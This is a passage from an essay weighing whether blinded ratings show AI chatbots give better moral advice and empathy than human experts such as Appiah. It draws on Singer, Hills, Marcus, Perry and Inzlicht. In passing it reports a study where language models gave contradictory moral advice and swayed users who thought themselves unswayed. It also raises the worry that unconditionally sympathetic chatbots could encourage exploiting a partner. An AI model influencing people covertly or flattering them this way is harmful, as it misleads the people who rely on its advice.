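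Singer also answered Gilbert Ryle, who thought that knowing right from wrong was a matter of caring about it, and that an honest man is therefore not an expert at anything. Singer agreed that caring is essential but denied that it is enough. If a rich man overpays you, honesty requires telling him, but charity may favor sending the money to famine relief, and wanting to be good does not settle which to do.

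A chatbot does fairly well by Singer's standards. It has a great deal of information, including the relevant arguments, and no personal interest, such as a taste for meat, to bias its reasoning. The raters do badly, since most had time for only a quick reading, whereas Appiah has a week and a library. So anyone who accepts Singer's case for moral expertise has reason both to take chatbots seriously as advisers and to doubt the votes in their favor. Someone who rejects it on the grounds that one moral view is as good as another must also give up the claim that AI shows better moral judgment.

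Singer explains why some people should be better at ethics, but not who they are. Schuster and Kilov take up the philosopher Sarah McGrath's point that ordinary ways of settling disputes between experts often fail in ethics. Dermatologists who disagree about a mole can order a biopsy, but ethicists have no comparable test. They have no professional consensus to appeal to either, because philosophers disagree about particular cases, general principles and the nature of morality itself.

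Reasoning is easier to check than conclusions. Singer (2015), in *From Moral Neutrality to Effective Altruism*, points out that teachers do not grade ethics essays by whether they agree with the conclusions. In much of his work, Singer looks for incoherence in people's moral beliefs. Most people think it very wrong to let a child drown in a pond to save an expensive pair of shoes, yet do not condemn failing to save a distant child at similar cost. This doesn't prove which belief is mistaken, but a person who holds both needs to explain how they are consistent.

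Researchers could build part of an answer key for advice in a similar way. Graders could check whether the advice gets facts in the letter wrong, gives reasons that don't support its conclusion, or relies on principles that the adviser would abandon in a parallel case. Scientific American's *Please Don’t Take Moral Advice from ChatGPT* describes a 2023 study that could be a starting point for another test. In that study, language models gave contradictory moral advice depending on how someone worded the question. If raters preferred the model's answer to Appiah's both when it recommended confessing and when it recommended silence, their votes could hardly reflect which decision was right. Newer models may contradict themselves less, but a researcher can always ask one to argue for each side.

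### Advice that a person should not simply accept

People might have reason not to defer even to a reliable moral expert. A traveler who asks for train times can just believe the answer, but philosophers have called doing the same on a moral question "off-putting" and "fishy", according to *A plea for moral deference*, which views it more favorably. Alison Hills, the best-known critic, argued in *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009) that adults have strong reasons not to settle moral questions by taking another person's word. In her view, they need moral understanding, a grasp of why an act is wrong. *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* reports that both Hills and McGrath consider deference incompatible with morally worthy action. A man who tells his wife the truth only because The Ethicist told him to has done the right thing, but perhaps not for a reason that earns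 him moral credit.

*Testimony and moral understanding* (2013) replies that this shows only that relying on testimony is less than ideal. Someone who cannot work out the answer alone would gain nothing by ignoring reliable advice. This seems right for an urgent decision. Still, a good adviser would normally try to provide understanding as well as a verdict. In *How moral philosophers can help society*, Mintz-Woo (2025) similarly says that moral philosophers can help people make more informed choices, even though people will still weigh the costs and benefits differently.

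If the aim is understanding, researchers could measure it without deciding which advice was correct. They could give each person one answer to read, then change a detail of the dilemma and ask the person what difference the change makes and why. Someone who had absorbed only the answer's verdict would struggle to explain this.

Useful advice may be unpleasant to read. Florian Richter (2026) argues in *Limitations of Computational Morality* that critical judgment develops through resistance, such as when good friends and teachers question an idea. An adviser who questions ideas in this way will probably lose some raters' votes.

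### Marcus's objection and what can be said against it

Gary Marcus objected that the casual judgments of crowd workers are no more reliable than Appiah's. He also told Scientific American that ethical dilemmas typically lack straightforward right and wrong answers.

These two points are in tension, because if dilemmas had no better or worse answers, Appiah's judgment could not be more reliable than anyone else's. Marcus can avoid the problem by saying that a dilemma may have several acceptable answers and many poor ones, and that telling them apart takes careful thought. On that reading, his objection is much the same as Goldman's problem.

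Christian Terwiesch, who helped run the Wharton studies, similarly conceded in the same article that the appeal of a model's moral advice is hard to separate from its delivery, because a persuasive adviser can also persuade people that the advice is good. The Wharton team had matched GPT-4's format to Appiah's, but persuasiveness is harder to edit out than bullet points because some of it comes from good reasons. A further worry is that participants in the 2023 study of inconsistent advice moved toward the model's recommendation while believing it had not influenced them.

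Defenders of the studies can reasonably reply that blinding removes the influence of an expert's prestige. A *New York Times* reader knows that Appiah is a distinguished professor with a famous column, and may find wisdom in a paragraph that would seem ordinary without his name. Reputation can mislead novices as badly as polish can, so people who object that raters prefer polish to substance should welcome blinding.

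Critics also cannot simply appeal to the experts, because the experts disagree with each other. The Wharton panel of academics and clergy did not show a clear preference for Appiah. The belief that Appiah is a better judge than a crowd worker also depends on human verdicts, those of the editors who hired him and the philosophers who promoted him. Goldman likewise treats credentials as a record of other experts' approval. A critic who refuses to count any human verdict makes it impossible to test whether AI or Appiah gives better advice.

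This reply answers anyone who would dismiss the votes entirely. If GPT-4's advice had been callous or absurd, several hundred readers would have noticed, so a tie with a professional ethicist is evidence that it was neither. But the reply does not show that the preferred advice is better. Blinding removes misleading evidence about the advisers without replacing it, so raters have to rely more on the text, including its polish.

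### The dispute over AI empathy

Ratings might prove more about emotional support, because the recipient's feelings can be part of what makes it successful. But Anat Perry, a psychologist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, thinks that blinded ratings miss what matters. *AI will never convey the essence of human empathy* (Perry, 2023) gives two reasons. First, people who learn that an AI wrote the words lose any sense that somebody shares their pain. Second, human empathy is valuable because it is demanding and limited, so people who receive it can infer that they matter to someone. They can't infer this from AI empathy, which takes the giver no effort.

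*In praise of empathic AI* was partly a response to Perry. Inzlicht and colleagues ask whether AI's expressions of empathy help the people who receive them, leaving aside whether AI can have empathy. They argue that people may confide more easily in a machine that will not judge them, and report that ChatGPT did not tire or favor one group over another in their informal tests. They also insist that users should know the source. Among other dangers, they warn that people might get used to tireless sympathy and find their friends' sympathy disappointing, and that a chatbot that sympathizes unconditionally might encourage someone to exploit a partner.

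Inzlicht (2024), in *The Anti-Anti Approach*, says the article was meant less to promote AI than to defend it from misguided criticism. The two sides are closer than their titles suggest. Inzlicht and colleagues accept that people may feel most cared for when someone has willingly made an effort for them, and call this an open empirical question. Perry and Inzlicht have since coauthored the review *AI-Generated Empathy*.

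Researchers still disagree about blinding. Hiding the author of an ethical argument removes a distraction, because the argument is equally sound whoever wrote it. But if Perry is right, hiding the author of a message of sympathy removes part of what the recipient would value. Inzlicht and colleagues can reply that they never relied on blinding and that what counts is how people feel when they know the source. By that measure, AI does less well than in blinded studies, but often still does well.

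Tagesson and Stenseke (2024), in *Do you feel like (A)I feel?*, object that Perry's argument makes the value of empathy depend on the recipient's attitude. They argue that a parent's empathy is valuable even if the child doesn't believe in it, and that therapy can be good for people who distrust therapists. They add that attitudes change, citing an experiment by Pataranutaporn and colleagues in which people who were led to think that an AI had caring motives found it more empathetic. But this example is awkward for their side, because if telling people that a program cares is enough to make it seem caring, people's feeling that something cares is poor evidence that it does.

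The philosopher Jason D'Cruz, who co-wrote *In praise of empathic AI*, has a similar doubt about the ratings. He raised it in a comment on Inzlicht and Cameron's *AI Alarmism Trades on Fear, Not Facts*, which defends the studies against psychologist Molly Crockett's charge that they are "rigged" in AI's favor. Inzlicht and Cameron point out that thousands of people do seek written support from strangers online. D'Cruz agreed that written empathy can be genuine, but thought raters comparing two passages assess only the "virtuosity" of a performance. He suggested that a language model would probably also win a contest to write the most passive-aggressive letter, and that nobody would conclude from this that AI surpasses humans in passive aggression.

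The comparison is good, but it doesn't show that the performance is worthless. Nobody benefits from receiving a passive-aggressive letter, but a lonely person may sleep better after a kind one. People also judge one another's empathy by words and behavior, and a tired nurse who says the right thing without feeling much still helps the patient.

Perry's more recent work strengthens the argument. *Empathy as a predictive signal* (2026) proposes that empathy changes what people expect from a relationship, including how close it will be and whether the other person will stand by them. A friend who sits through a long, tearful phone call gives some evidence that they would be willing to help next month. The abstract of Perry's 2026 conference talk, *The Predictive Value of Empathy or Why We Devalue Empathy From AI*, reports that perceived human effort strongly predicted empathy and trust in experiments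 that varied the effort involved.

On this account, feeling cared for is both pleasant and evidence that someone will be there later. The feeling can mislead, even when the recipient reports it sincerely and gives the reply top marks. It is partly accurate with a chatbot, which will reliably answer again at two in the morning, when many friends won't. But a chatbot won't drive anyone to the hospital, or remember the anniversary of a death because it misses the person too.

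Thornton compares AI empathy to a placebo and argues that even clear benefits might not justify using it. A sugar pill can bring real relief, but doctors usually have to mislead the patient to provide it. Inzlicht and colleagues' demand for openness partly answers this objection, because someone who feels better despite knowing that a chatbot wrote the message has not been deceived about its source, though they might still overestimate how much the chatbot understands or cares.

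People also seem to want different things from empathy. In one of Perry's experiments, according to Nautilus' *Your Chatbot “Friend” Is Only Pretending to Like You* (2025), 60% of participants took a chatbot's immediate answer, while 40% chose to wait for a human reply. Those who waited said they wanted someone who could truly understand them and share some of their emotions. Someone who wants to calm down before a job interview may need only to feel understood, and their own rating nearly settles whether the reply was good. But if someone wants to know whether anybody would notice if they disappeared, a high rating for a chatbot's reply doesn't answer that question.
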